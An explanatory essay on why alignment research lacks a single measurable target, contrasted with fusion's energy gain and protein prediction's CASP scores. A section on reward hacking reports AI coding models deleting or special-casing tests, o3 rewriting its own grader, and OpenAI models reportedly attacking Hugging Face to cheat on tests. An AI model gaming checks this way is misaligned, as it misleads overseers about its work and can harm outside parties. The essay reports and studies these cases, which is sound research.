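# Why alignment research has no single measurable target, unlike fusion and protein folding

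## The comparison and the terms it needs

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. "Alignment" also refers to the property itself, and a system that behaves this way is called aligned. The field has no agreed number for measuring its progress. Fusion researchers had energy gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in across a stated boundary. Researchers predicting protein structures had GDT_TS, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the one found by experiment.

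Alignment research does produce papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey from mid-2026, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It found nine papers on AI safety, the wider area that includes alignment, in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. A broader count, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 English-language articles with at least one American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with at least one Chinese author. The Chinese count grew by 365 percent over the period.

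The paper counts cannot show whether the alignment problem is getting closer to being solved. The conference survey classified papers by title and abstract, and it left out the preprints and blog posts where much of the work appears. It also dropped a plan to score each paper's relevance to the most serious risks, because language models judged this poorly and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

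Alignment researchers disagree about how much of the problem is solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article from early 2026, reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Others in the article held that nobody had yet tackled the hardest part, overseeing systems cleverer than people. Someone can hold both views. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned."

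### One failure, up close

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. An AI coding assistant asked to get the tests to pass can either fix the bug or tamper with the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file."

They then counted such cases by taking coding tasks from existing collections and altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. In their simplest example, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function says 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test. A model can pass only by some trick, such as adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. They told the models to put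 the written instructions ahead of the tests. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, still cheated on 76 percent of a set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

Lack of skill does not explain this, because a model can describe what its user wants and still do something else. Alignment research tries to close that gap. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI models, describes OpenAI's model o3 rewriting the code that was supposed to grade it. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

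Newer models still engage in reward hacking, the field's name for scoring highly by a route nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases up to the summer of 2026. In the most serious, in July 2026, OpenAI models launched cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. The studies Rogero reviews disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third group found the opposite. Researchers thus disagree about the trend even for a single narrow failure that programs can often score automatically.

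In machine learning, training adjusts a model's internal numbers over many examples or attempts so that its outputs score better on some measure. An evaluation is an organised test of what a trained model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that different groups can compare their results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as the most common response so far to the risks of AI, and traces them to the standardised tests that computer scientists have long used to compare machines and programs.

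### Targets, and things that resemble them

A measurable target needs a quantity and a way to measure it that rival researchers accept, so that the result does not depend on who reports it. It also needs a threshold that, once crossed, counts as success for the whole field, and a link between the quantity and what people want. Without that link, reaching the threshold would have little value.

Lead in tap water is an everyday example. The quantity is micrograms of lead per litre, laboratories agree on how to measure it, the law sets a limit, and the link is that lead harms children. A town can settle fairly quickly whether its water passes, even if it argues for years about who should pay for new pipes.

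A progress metric is a number whose rise the field accepts as progress, whether or not it has a threshold that marks the end. A chess player's rating is an example. Everybody agrees on how to compute it, and higher is better, but no rating marks the point where a player has nothing left to improve.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. Schools use exam marks because they can't measure understanding directly. Targets are often proxies. People want affordable electricity from fusion, and energy gain is only a proxy for that.

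A milestone is an event that has either happened or not, such as a child's first steps. Those steps give the parents little idea of when the child will run. Researchers have proposed milestones for alignment. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagines a very powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money. If researchers could program it to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, a large share of alignment research would be complete. This milestone is clear enough, but it provides no scale for measuring how close researchers are to reaching it, and few people would be willing to run the test on a system that might fail.

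Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When teachers under pressure to raise marks drill past papers, marks go up without any improvement in understanding. Rogero describes the same mechanism in AI training. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore asks that an evaluation's tasks and scoring capture what the evaluator meant to measure and resist gaming by the model.

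### The wish for an ImageNet or a CASP

Machine learning researchers have long used benchmarks to guide their work, and people most readily cite ImageNet, a 2009 collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A program has to name what is in each picture. *Understanding benchmarks and motivating evaluations*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that ImageNet was appealing because teams used the same pictures, so everyone knew what it meant when one team reported 95 percent and another 98.

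In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) proposed creating benchmarks for AI safety. She wrote that benchmarks were rare in safety but common everywhere else in machine learning, and that they would make it much easier to track the field's progress and move resources to the most productive work. Forum writers of the same period cited ImageNet and CASP, the blind test of protein-structure prediction run every two years since 1994, as benchmarks that had guided research enormously. They credited CASP with a part in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The hope was that a good enough test would guide alignment research in the same way.

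The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, recommends that a benchmark have a single headline number with a clear floor and ceiling, include enough test items to detect a one-percent improvement, and stay fixed so that results remain comparable over the years. If a benchmark still needs people to decide how well a system did, they argue, its designers have no well-formed idea of what doing well is. By that standard, a good deal of alignment is not ready for a benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside also warn that researchers may solve a benchmark without solving the problem behind it. A benchmark provides a quantity and a procedure, and perhaps a ceiling that could serve as a threshold, but somebody has to separately establish the link to what people want.

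*Making progress bars for Alignment*, a call for participants in a January 2025 hackathon, argues that alignment lacks good benchmarks because not enough people have tried to make them. It contrasts alignment with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, which has hard benchmarks that serve as flawed but usable targets. The organisers still expected problems with benchmarks, since they also asked some participants to build models that would score highly on a safety benchmark without having the values its makers were looking for. One LessWrong reader of *Race to the Top* at first agreed strongly with Duan and asked only how to keep the benchmarks from being gamed. Two years later, the same reader wrote that it is extremely hard to make a benchmark anyone can trust far beyond its own test cases, and that much existing alignment theory amounts to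 an attempt to make one.

### The disanalogy as an argument

The case against carrying lessons over from fusion and protein folding runs as follows.

1. Fusion research and protein-structure prediction each had a measurable target.
2. Alignment has none.
3. A measurable target is what lets outsiders tell a stall, in which output continues but the central problem gets no closer to solution, from an advance.
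4. So nobody can read the histories of those two fields across to alignment without adjustment.

Predictions that alignment will progress like protein folding, slowly and then all at once, or like fusion, rely on the shape of a curve of measured progress, and alignment has no such curve to compare. This is equally compatible with alignment being nearly solved or stuck.

The first premise is the least disputed, though energy gain and structural accuracy both leave things out. A fusion plant's energy gain can be high or low depending on the boundary at which it is measured, and an accurate model of a folded protein doesn't explain how the protein folds.

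The second has defenders and critics. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, complains that alignment researchers do not know how to tell whether their work is succeeding. METR makes a related point: research on making AI more capable has sturdier measures of success, such as how fast a piece of code runs. Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes the other side in *Alignment is not solved*. He names several areas where researchers have made progress measurable and singles out automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Despite its imperfections, he calls this "the best alignment metric we have to date." But this metric tracks progress, and Leike proposes no score at which the field could stop. He expects that once people can no longer follow what models do, improving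 them will feel like trying to raise a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His evidence bears on whether alignment can have useful metrics, which is a weaker claim than that it has a target.

The third premise matters most to the argument. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates fields where success means making a number go up from what he calls normal science, such as biology and physics. People judge normal science by whether experiments were well run and predictions came true, and he thinks they have done so rather well without any single number. If he is right, a field can tell whether it is advancing without a target, and much alignment research is experimental enough to be judged this way. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, where the only check is further thinking and arguing, and he notes that people disagree about which existing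 alignment research is good. This disagreement is a particular problem for outsiders, because a layman who cannot follow a physics experiment can still rely on the agreement of physicists, while alignment researchers agree much less.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raises a different objection to the premise in the comments under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He argues that the greatest scientific advances bring new concepts that no existing metric could have measured, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks a particular one could be good. If Ngo is right, a field can show little progress on its own metrics while it is learning the most.

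## Net energy gain as the target of fusion research

Fusion research got its measurable target from a calculation John Lawson made in 1955 at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment. He worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a fuel must be for fusion to give back more energy than it takes. His report stayed secret until 1957, and fusion researchers have measured their progress against his result ever since.

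Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest reaction to start uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. It produces a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which takes temperatures of around a hundred million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Some experiments hold a thin plasma in a magnetic field for seconds, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use lasers to compress a pellet of fuel, which fuses before it flies apart.

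### The Lawson condition

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion*, rederive Lawson's result from a balance between heat gained and heat lost. In a plasma with n nuclei per cubic metre, half deuterium and half tritium, the number of reactions per second in each cubic metre is n/2 times n/2 times the reactivity, ⟨σv⟩. σ is the target area one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and the angle brackets mean an average over the speeds in the plasma. Reactivity depends only on the fuel and its temperature.

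Each reaction yields one alpha particle with energy ε_α, which is the 3.5 MeV given above. Alpha particles carry an electric charge, so a magnetic field or dense fuel can keep them inside the plasma, where they heat it. The neutrons have no charge and escape. The plasma therefore heats itself, per cubic metre, at a rate of

n²⟨σv⟩ε_α / 4

On the other side of the balance, the plasma holds 3nT of thermal energy per cubic metre, where T is the temperature in units of energy. (Each particle has an average of 3T/2, and there is one electron for every nucleus.) The confinement time τ is how long it takes for that much energy to leak out, so the plasma loses 3nT/τ per second. It stays hot without outside help if

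n²⟨σv⟩ε_α / 4 ≥ 3nT / τ

and dividing by n and rearranging gives the Lawson condition:

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ε_α)

A plasma that meets it has ignited, in the physicists' original sense of the word.

This version leaves out the X-rays that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. The energy lost this way grows with the square of density, as fusion heating does, so packing the fuel more tightly can't overcome the loss. Lawson found that the fuel must reach at least 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), about 50 million degrees, for the alpha particles to replace the energy lost to radiation. With radiation included, Wurzel and Hsu found that the lowest nτ that gives ignition is 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, at 26 keV.

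The same inequality applies to every method of confining the plasma. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, held 3.3 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre and kept their heat for about half a second. In 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, compressed its fuel to roughly 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre for 89 trillionths of a second.

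Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, of density, temperature and confinement time. This is a single number that anyone can plot against the year. Tokamak researchers like it because nT is proportional to pressure, which limits their machines more directly than density does. The lowest triple product that gives ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV.

### Where "energy in" begins

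Ignition is an all-or-nothing condition, and energy gain, Q, fills in the scale below it. Suppose a plasma has reached a fraction x of the nτ it needs for ignition at its temperature. Ignoring radiation, its alpha particles replace a fraction x of the heat it loses, and outside heating has to supply the remaining 1 − x. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so total fusion power is 5x on the same scale. Dividing one by the other,

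Q = 5x / (1 − x)

A plasma one-sixth of the way to ignition breaks even, with a gain (Q) of 1. Halfway to ignition Q is 5, and nine-tenths of the way it is 45. At ignition the outside heating falls to zero and Q becomes infinite.

The gain depends, though, on what counts as "energy in", and Wurzel and Hsu define four gains that count it differently. The NIF's shot (a single firing of the laser) of 5 December 2022 shows how much the choice matters. The laser put 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light into a small metal can, which turned the light into X-rays. The X-rays blasted off the surface of a fuel capsule inside the can, and the recoil crushed the fuel, which released 3.15 MJ. Relative to the laser light, that is a gain of 1.54. A later, peer-reviewed yield of 3.1 MJ lowers the gain to 1.51.

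| Gain | Energy out | Energy in | December 2022 shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion energy | Energy the fuel absorbs | About 170 |
| Scientific gain | Fusion energy | Light or other heating that reaches the target or enters the plasma vessel | 1.54 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy | Electricity drawn from the grid | About 0.01, or 0.15 with a better laser |
| Engineering gain | Electricity left over to sell | Electricity fed back to run the machine | About −0.9, even with a better laser |

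The fuel gain is high because, in experiments of this type, only about 0.9 percent of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. Press reports at the time put the electricity used for the shot at roughly 300 MJ, about a hundred times the fusion output, so the wall-plug gain was about 0.01. The NIF is a research machine and was not designed for efficiency. Wurzel and Hsu expect lasers for power plants to turn about a tenth of their electricity into light, and such a laser would have needed 20.5 MJ of electricity for the same shot.

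Engineering gain also counts the losses in turning heat back into electricity. If a steam turbine recovers 40 percent of all the heat, a plant with that better laser needs a scientific gain of 24 just to power itself. A tokamak plant, whose heating systems are about 70 percent efficient, needs about 2.6. Wurzel and Hsu suggest that a plant worth building needs a scientific gain of at least 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets. They regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight.

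A scientific gain of 1 isn't necessary for selling electricity, either. Wurzel and Hsu describe a hypothetical machine that converts 95 percent of its output into electricity and delivers 90 percent of the electricity it recycles to the plasma as heat. It would have electricity to spare at a scientific gain of 0.5, because most of the heating energy would be recovered and reused. No deuterium–tritium plant with an ordinary steam cycle could do this, but the example shows that the threshold at 1 marks progress in plasma physics and has no fixed relation to a working power station.

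When fusion researchers announce a gain without saying which one, they usually mean scientific gain, and the rest of this section does the same.

### How the records have moved

Wurzel and Hsu's plots of record fusion results show long periods of slow progress and sudden periods of fast progress. Tokamaks had their fast period first. The Soviet T-3 machine reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, and by 1978 an American tokamak, Alcator A, had reached 2.4 × 10¹⁹. This was a 1,200-fold increase in nine years, a doubling roughly every ten or eleven months. A further 33-fold increase took until the mid-1990s, when the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, which is still the tokamak record. JET's best gain, 0.63, dates from October 1997.

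Wurzel and Hsu find that many designs advanced rapidly at first, then slowed as they approached the conditions needed for breakeven. The common explanation, they report, is that each further step needed a much bigger and more expensive machine. The NIF cost $3.5 billion, and ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, more than $25 billion. Gain can also stay flat because researchers are pursuing other goals. JET ran deuterium–tritium campaigns again in 2021 and 2023, and the second released 69 MJ in one shot, the most of any fusion experiment. The gain was only 0.37, but the team had set out to hold a long pulse and rehearse for ITER.

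The laser record differs in that gain stayed low for years and then rose quickly. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) plot gain against date for the first time. The NIF's best gain was 0.01 in 2013 and 0.03 in 2017, and was still 0.03 at the end of 2019. It rose to 0.09 in February 2021 and to 0.69 that August. A shot in September 2022 reached 0.59, and one in December exceeded 1.

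The arithmetic of ignition accounts for much of that jump. In laser fusion of this kind, only about 0.6 percent of the laser's energy becomes heat in the central spot where burning starts. The idealised formula for gain is then Q = 0.03x / (1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to ignition. Halfway there, the gain is 0.03, and it doesn't reach 1 until x is about 97 percent. A team could double its nτ and see almost no change on a chart of gain, then improve by a few percent more and see the gain rise sharply. Early theory also gave researchers little idea of how far off ignition was. Ignition took two million joules of laser energy. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, who directs the Livermore laboratory, recalled that John Nuckolls, the physicist behind its laser programme, first predicted it would take about 1,000.

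Gains have risen since December 2022, though unevenly. Wurzel and Hsu list gains of 2.36 in February 2024, 1.86 in November 2024 and 2.44 in February 2025. Their highest figure is from April 2025, when 2.1 MJ of laser light produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13. Even with the more efficient laser assumed above, the wall-plug gain would be only 0.41.

No magnetic machine has yet broken even. The next most likely to do so is SPARC, a tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts around a new type of superconducting magnet. Trabish reported in August that the company's chief executive considered the machine about 80 percent complete (*Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). A few days later, Shankland wrote on the company's own blog that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", initially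 at low power (*Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). The company designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short of the design and still exceed the break-even gain of 1. The company had also tested 13 of the main magnets, the part that outside reviewers had doubted most. All of this comes from a company raising money, and SPARC had yet to make its first plasma. Wurzel and Hsu tentatively date its results to 2027, with a projected triple product about eight times TFTR's record.

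### Several thresholds in place of one

Lawson wanted criteria for a useful reactor, rather than for breakeven or ignition. He assumed that a plant could turn a third of its heat into useful energy. For every unit of energy put in, a plant with gain Q gets Q units from fusion and recovers the original unit as heat. The useful energy, (Q + 1)/3, must be at least 1, so Q must be at least 2. Most people now take the Lawson criterion to mean the conditions for ignition, so Wurzel and Hsu advise anyone using the term to say whether they mean ignition or a particular gain.

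"Ignition" has had a similar history. In laser fusion it came to have so many meanings that in 1997 a National Academies report reviewing the American programme defined it as a fusion yield greater than the laser energy. This means a scientific gain above 1, which differs from the self-heating condition derived above. The NIF's shot of August 2021 met the self-heating condition, because its central hot spot ignited and the burn began to spread into the colder fuel around it, but its gain of 0.69 fell short of the Academies' definition. The NIF met that definition sixteen months later.

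The shot with the highest triple product doesn't always have the highest gain. TFTR's record shot had a gain of just 0.16. JET's best shot had a triple product of about 4.7 × 10²⁰, some 40 percent lower, but about four times the gain. TFTR owed its record to an extremely high temperature, above 40 keV, whereas the triple product is a good guide to gain only between about 10 and 30 keV. It can also mislead at low temperatures. In 2018 MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes magnetised fuel with an electric current, reached the triple product that marks breakeven for a tokamak, but at 2.6 keV, far too cold for that threshold to apply. A physicist can trade density against confinement time without changing the gain, but the temperature still has to be in the right range.

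The triple product guided fusion research for decades, but it becomes misleading for laser experiments once the fuel ignites. An NIF shot in August 2017 had a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and a gain of 0.03. The August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product, 1.6 × 10²², but more than twenty times the gain. Fuel that ignites blows itself apart faster, which shortens the confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting NIF's triple product after the 2021 shot and track later shots by gain alone.

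None of these figures shows whether a fusion plant would pay for itself. In *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026) propose an economic gain, Q_econ, modelled on Lawson's. It compares a plant's yearly income with its yearly costs per square metre of an imaginary surface around the fuel, through which all the energy must pass. A plant needs a Q_econ of at least 1 to have any prospect of a return. Whyte and colleagues call this threshold "necessary, but insufficient", because no model includes every cost.

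Ten parameters determine Q_econ. Three concern the surface and its wear: the fusion power passing through each square metre, the total energy the surface can take before it fails, and the time needed to replace it. Two more are the price of the energy sold, less running costs, and the fraction of fusion energy that becomes a saleable product. The rest are the cost of fuel targets per unit of energy, the cost of a new surface, the cost of the plant, the interest rate and the plant's lifetime. Energy gain enters only through the saleable fraction, so it could rise a great deal while the other nine parameters stayed the same.

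Some of those nine also conflict with each other. Suppose a reactor wall can absorb 10 megawatt-years per square metre and takes a year to replace. At 2 megawatts per square metre it lasts five years, so the plant runs for five years out of every six. Doubling the power wears the wall out in two and a half years, so the plant runs only 71 percent of the time and needs a new wall every three and a half years instead of every six. Laser plants also have to pay for targets, because each shot destroys a precisely made capsule and its metal can. The record shot of April 2025 released enough heat to make just under one kilowatt-hour of electricity, before subtracting what the laser uses. That electricity would sell for about five cents at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

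Q_econ is closer than energy gain to what people want from fusion, but it is much harder to measure. Scientific gain requires only two measurements from a completed experiment, while Q_econ requires ten numbers from a commercial plant, which nobody has built. Any value of Q_econ is therefore a forecast for now, and a rise in interest rates would lower it even if the machine stayed the same. Investors evidently consider more than scientific gain, since most private fusion companies have chosen designs with poorer records on temperature and nτ in the hope that they will be cheaper to build and easier for the public to accept.

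Fusion research has had several thresholds rather than a single target. Ignition of the fuel, a scientific gain of 1, a wall-plug gain of 1 and surplus electricity are each physical events, and anyone can say in advance what would count as reaching them. Researchers have to argue separately for how these thresholds relate to affordable power. The field does agree on measurement, though that agreement took some work. While a plasma is warming up, part of the heating goes into raising its temperature instead of replacing lost heat. JET's team subtracted that part from the energy put in, which made the gain look higher, and TFTR's team did not. Wurzel and Hsu recalculated JET's results by TFTR's rule so that breakeven would mean the same thing for both. They also warn that promoters of a design sometimes inflate its triple product, especially in unpublished material, by using the length of the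 pulse where the formula calls for the energy confinement time. A rival can catch that mistake by recalculating the triple product from the published density, temperature and confinement time.

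## Prediction accuracy as the target of protein-structure research

In the early 1990s, researchers predicting protein structures could not check one another's claims the way fusion teams can. Some reported rapid progress, but their methods did much worse in practical use. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) suspect that some of the successes were "postdiction", in which researchers "predicted" structures they already knew.

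A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain usually folds into a definite three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen's refolding experiment of 1961 showed that the order of the amino acids encodes the shape, so anyone who knows the sequence should in principle be able to work out the structure. Doing so is called the prediction problem. Solving it would save a great deal of labour, because biologists can read a sequence off a gene cheaply, while finding one structure in the laboratory takes expensive equipment and sometimes years.

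### A test with hidden answers

John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues started CASP in 1994 to test predictions on structures the predictors had not already seen. This was meant to prevent unintentional bias as well as deliberate cheating. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that even careful tests against published structures can bias predictions towards the known answer.

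Each round begins with a request to laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to determine, or have determined but not published. The laboratories keep their results out of papers, preprints, databases and conference talks until the prediction season ends. The organisers post only each protein's sequence. Teams typically have three weeks to submit models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory structures. The assessors see team numbers instead of names, and may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. Afterwards the organisers publish all the models and scores, and everyone meets to discuss them.

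The procedure depends on someone determining each structure by other means, which sometimes doesn't happen in time. According to *Target highlights in CASP13*, laboratories offered 75 targets for the 2018 round. The organisers cancelled eight of them because the structure was still unavailable when judging began or because information about it had come out early.

### Scoring a model

GDT_TS, which CASP adopted in its third round, compares the positions of one carbon atom per amino acid, the alpha carbon. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, looks for the best fit, and counts how many alpha carbons lie close to their true positions. It uses four cutoffs, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart, so the loosest cutoff allows an error of roughly two links. If P₁ is the percentage within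 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Amino acids in a protein chain are called residues. If a model of a 100-residue protein places 60 residues within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 95 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. The counts overlap, so a residue within 1 Å contributes to all four percentages and one 3 Å off contributes to only two. A residue more than 8 Å off adds nothing, however far away it is.

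That last property limits the effect of a single bad stretch on the score. Suppose another model of 100 residues is perfect except for ten at one end, which are 30 Å out of place. Its GDT_TS is 90. The more traditional measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging. With the other 90 residues lined up exactly, it comes to 9.5 Å, which would suggest that the whole model was wrong.

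Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to what the scores mean:

| GDT_TS | What the model gets right |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Very little; the model is largely random |
| About 50 | The overall course of the chain |
| About 70 | The overall course and the local shape |
| Above 80 | More and more of the detail |
| Above 95 | As much as a model built from experimental data |

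Other specialists set different thresholds. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, take a score of 70 to mean only that the protein chain's overall course is correct. CASP's organisers treat about 90 as the level that rivals experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, explain that laboratory structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction is very unlikely to score 100. In earlier rounds, the trend lines for the easiest proteins levelled off near 90. This threshold depends on how accurate the experiments are, unlike fusion's break-even point, which follows from the definition of gain.

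### Fourteen flat years and two jumps

Predictions for the hardest targets in the first CASP were essentially random. After the second, in 1996, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores improved over the next three rounds, mainly on targets of medium difficulty. Better search tools let teams find more distant relatives of a target protein. Related proteins have much the same fold, so teams could use a relative's known structure as a template.

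Scores then hardly improved from CASP5 in 2002 until CASP12 in 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the organisers Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) still reported improvements for the 2006 round: models that improved on the best single template, automatic servers that were catching up with human teams, and new ways of estimating a model's quality.

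The next advance used an idea as old as CASP, that when two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers could try to infer contacts by lining up the sequences of many related proteins and looking for positions that change together. For years this worked badly. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C can also vary together without touching, and methods that examined one pair at a time could not distinguish such pairs from real contacts. From about 2010, a technique called direct coupling analysis considered all the pairs at once and separated direct contacts from indirect ones much better. In 2017 researchers showed that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, could predict contacts well from fewer related proteins and turn them into estimated distances.

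At CASP13 in 2018, leading teams used such distances, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. The method had therefore been developing for several years while the main score was flat. Specialists had noticed this by 2016, when *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* listed evolutionary contacts among the techniques that CASP had shown to work.

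DeepMind entered its first version of AlphaFold in 2018 and beat every other team, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Its second version, AlphaFold2, was far ahead of the field in 2020, with a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 in the hardest category. Other teams beat it on only four targets. The rest of the field had improved too, and automatic servers from other groups did about as well as the best entries of 2018.

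Earlier systems had predicted distances and then built a structure from them in a separate step. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 as one network, from sequence to finished structure, so training improved the predicted structure directly instead of intermediate proxies. Bouatta and colleagues compare the problem to the board game Go, which DeepMind had mastered earlier. Both problems have an enormous number of possibilities, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. The protein data were about 175,000 experimental structures in a public archive and a much larger number of sequences. DeepMind could therefore train the network for agreement with experiment, which the assessors also used to judge predictions.

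### Target T1100

In August 2020, the assessors knew AlphaFold2 only as group 427. Its scores were so high that they suspected a trick. At an online meeting that month, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow".

Lupas and colleagues could find out by using a receptor protein from a microbe's cell membrane. They had held X-ray measurements of it for almost ten years but had not been able to work out its structure from them. When X-rays scatter off a crystal, a detector records the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases, meaning how the peaks of one wave line up with those of another. Researchers need the phases to calculate the structure. They can recover them by starting from a model that closely resembles the real protein, but no good enough model existed. The group entered the protein in CASP as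 target T1100, and the answer could not have leaked because nobody knew it.

AlphaFold2's models solved the structure readily, and the best of them scored about 80. The next best teams' models scored about 55. They had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help much in recovering the phases. The case ruled out cheating on this target and linked the score to something laboratories wanted.

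*Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) mentions five targets from that round whose structures experimenters solved with the help of CASP models. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, describes an outside study of 215 recent crystal structures that had originally required extra experiments to obtain the phases. Starting from AlphaFold models, the researchers recovered the phases for 208 of them without those experiments.

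### What "solved" covered

CASP's organisers announced the result on 30 November 2020 in the press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). In it, Andriy Kryshtafovych described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". According to a note at the end, about two-thirds of the targets had scored above 90, and the targets did not include protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), had a broader headline, "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology".

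Even for single chains, "solved" has had more than one threshold, as "ignition" has in fusion. A score above 50 usually means that the fold is right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that, by this standard, the 2018 results already solved the problem for most targets. The announcement that the problem was solved came two years later, when the models were as accurate as experiments. Lupas and colleagues also call the problem solved, but on two conditions: the program needs access to databases of known sequences and structures, and the protein has to be one that folds.

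A model can also score high despite an error in the part of a protein that matters most. One target in 2020 was a protein that the chickenpox virus uses to enter cells, and the best model of it scored 90. The laboratory that supplied the target was most interested in where an antibody attaches to the protein. Alexander and colleagues report that the model was off by about 5 Å and 3 Å in the two regions mainly involved. These regions make up a small fraction of the 622-residue chain, so the errors barely lowered the score.

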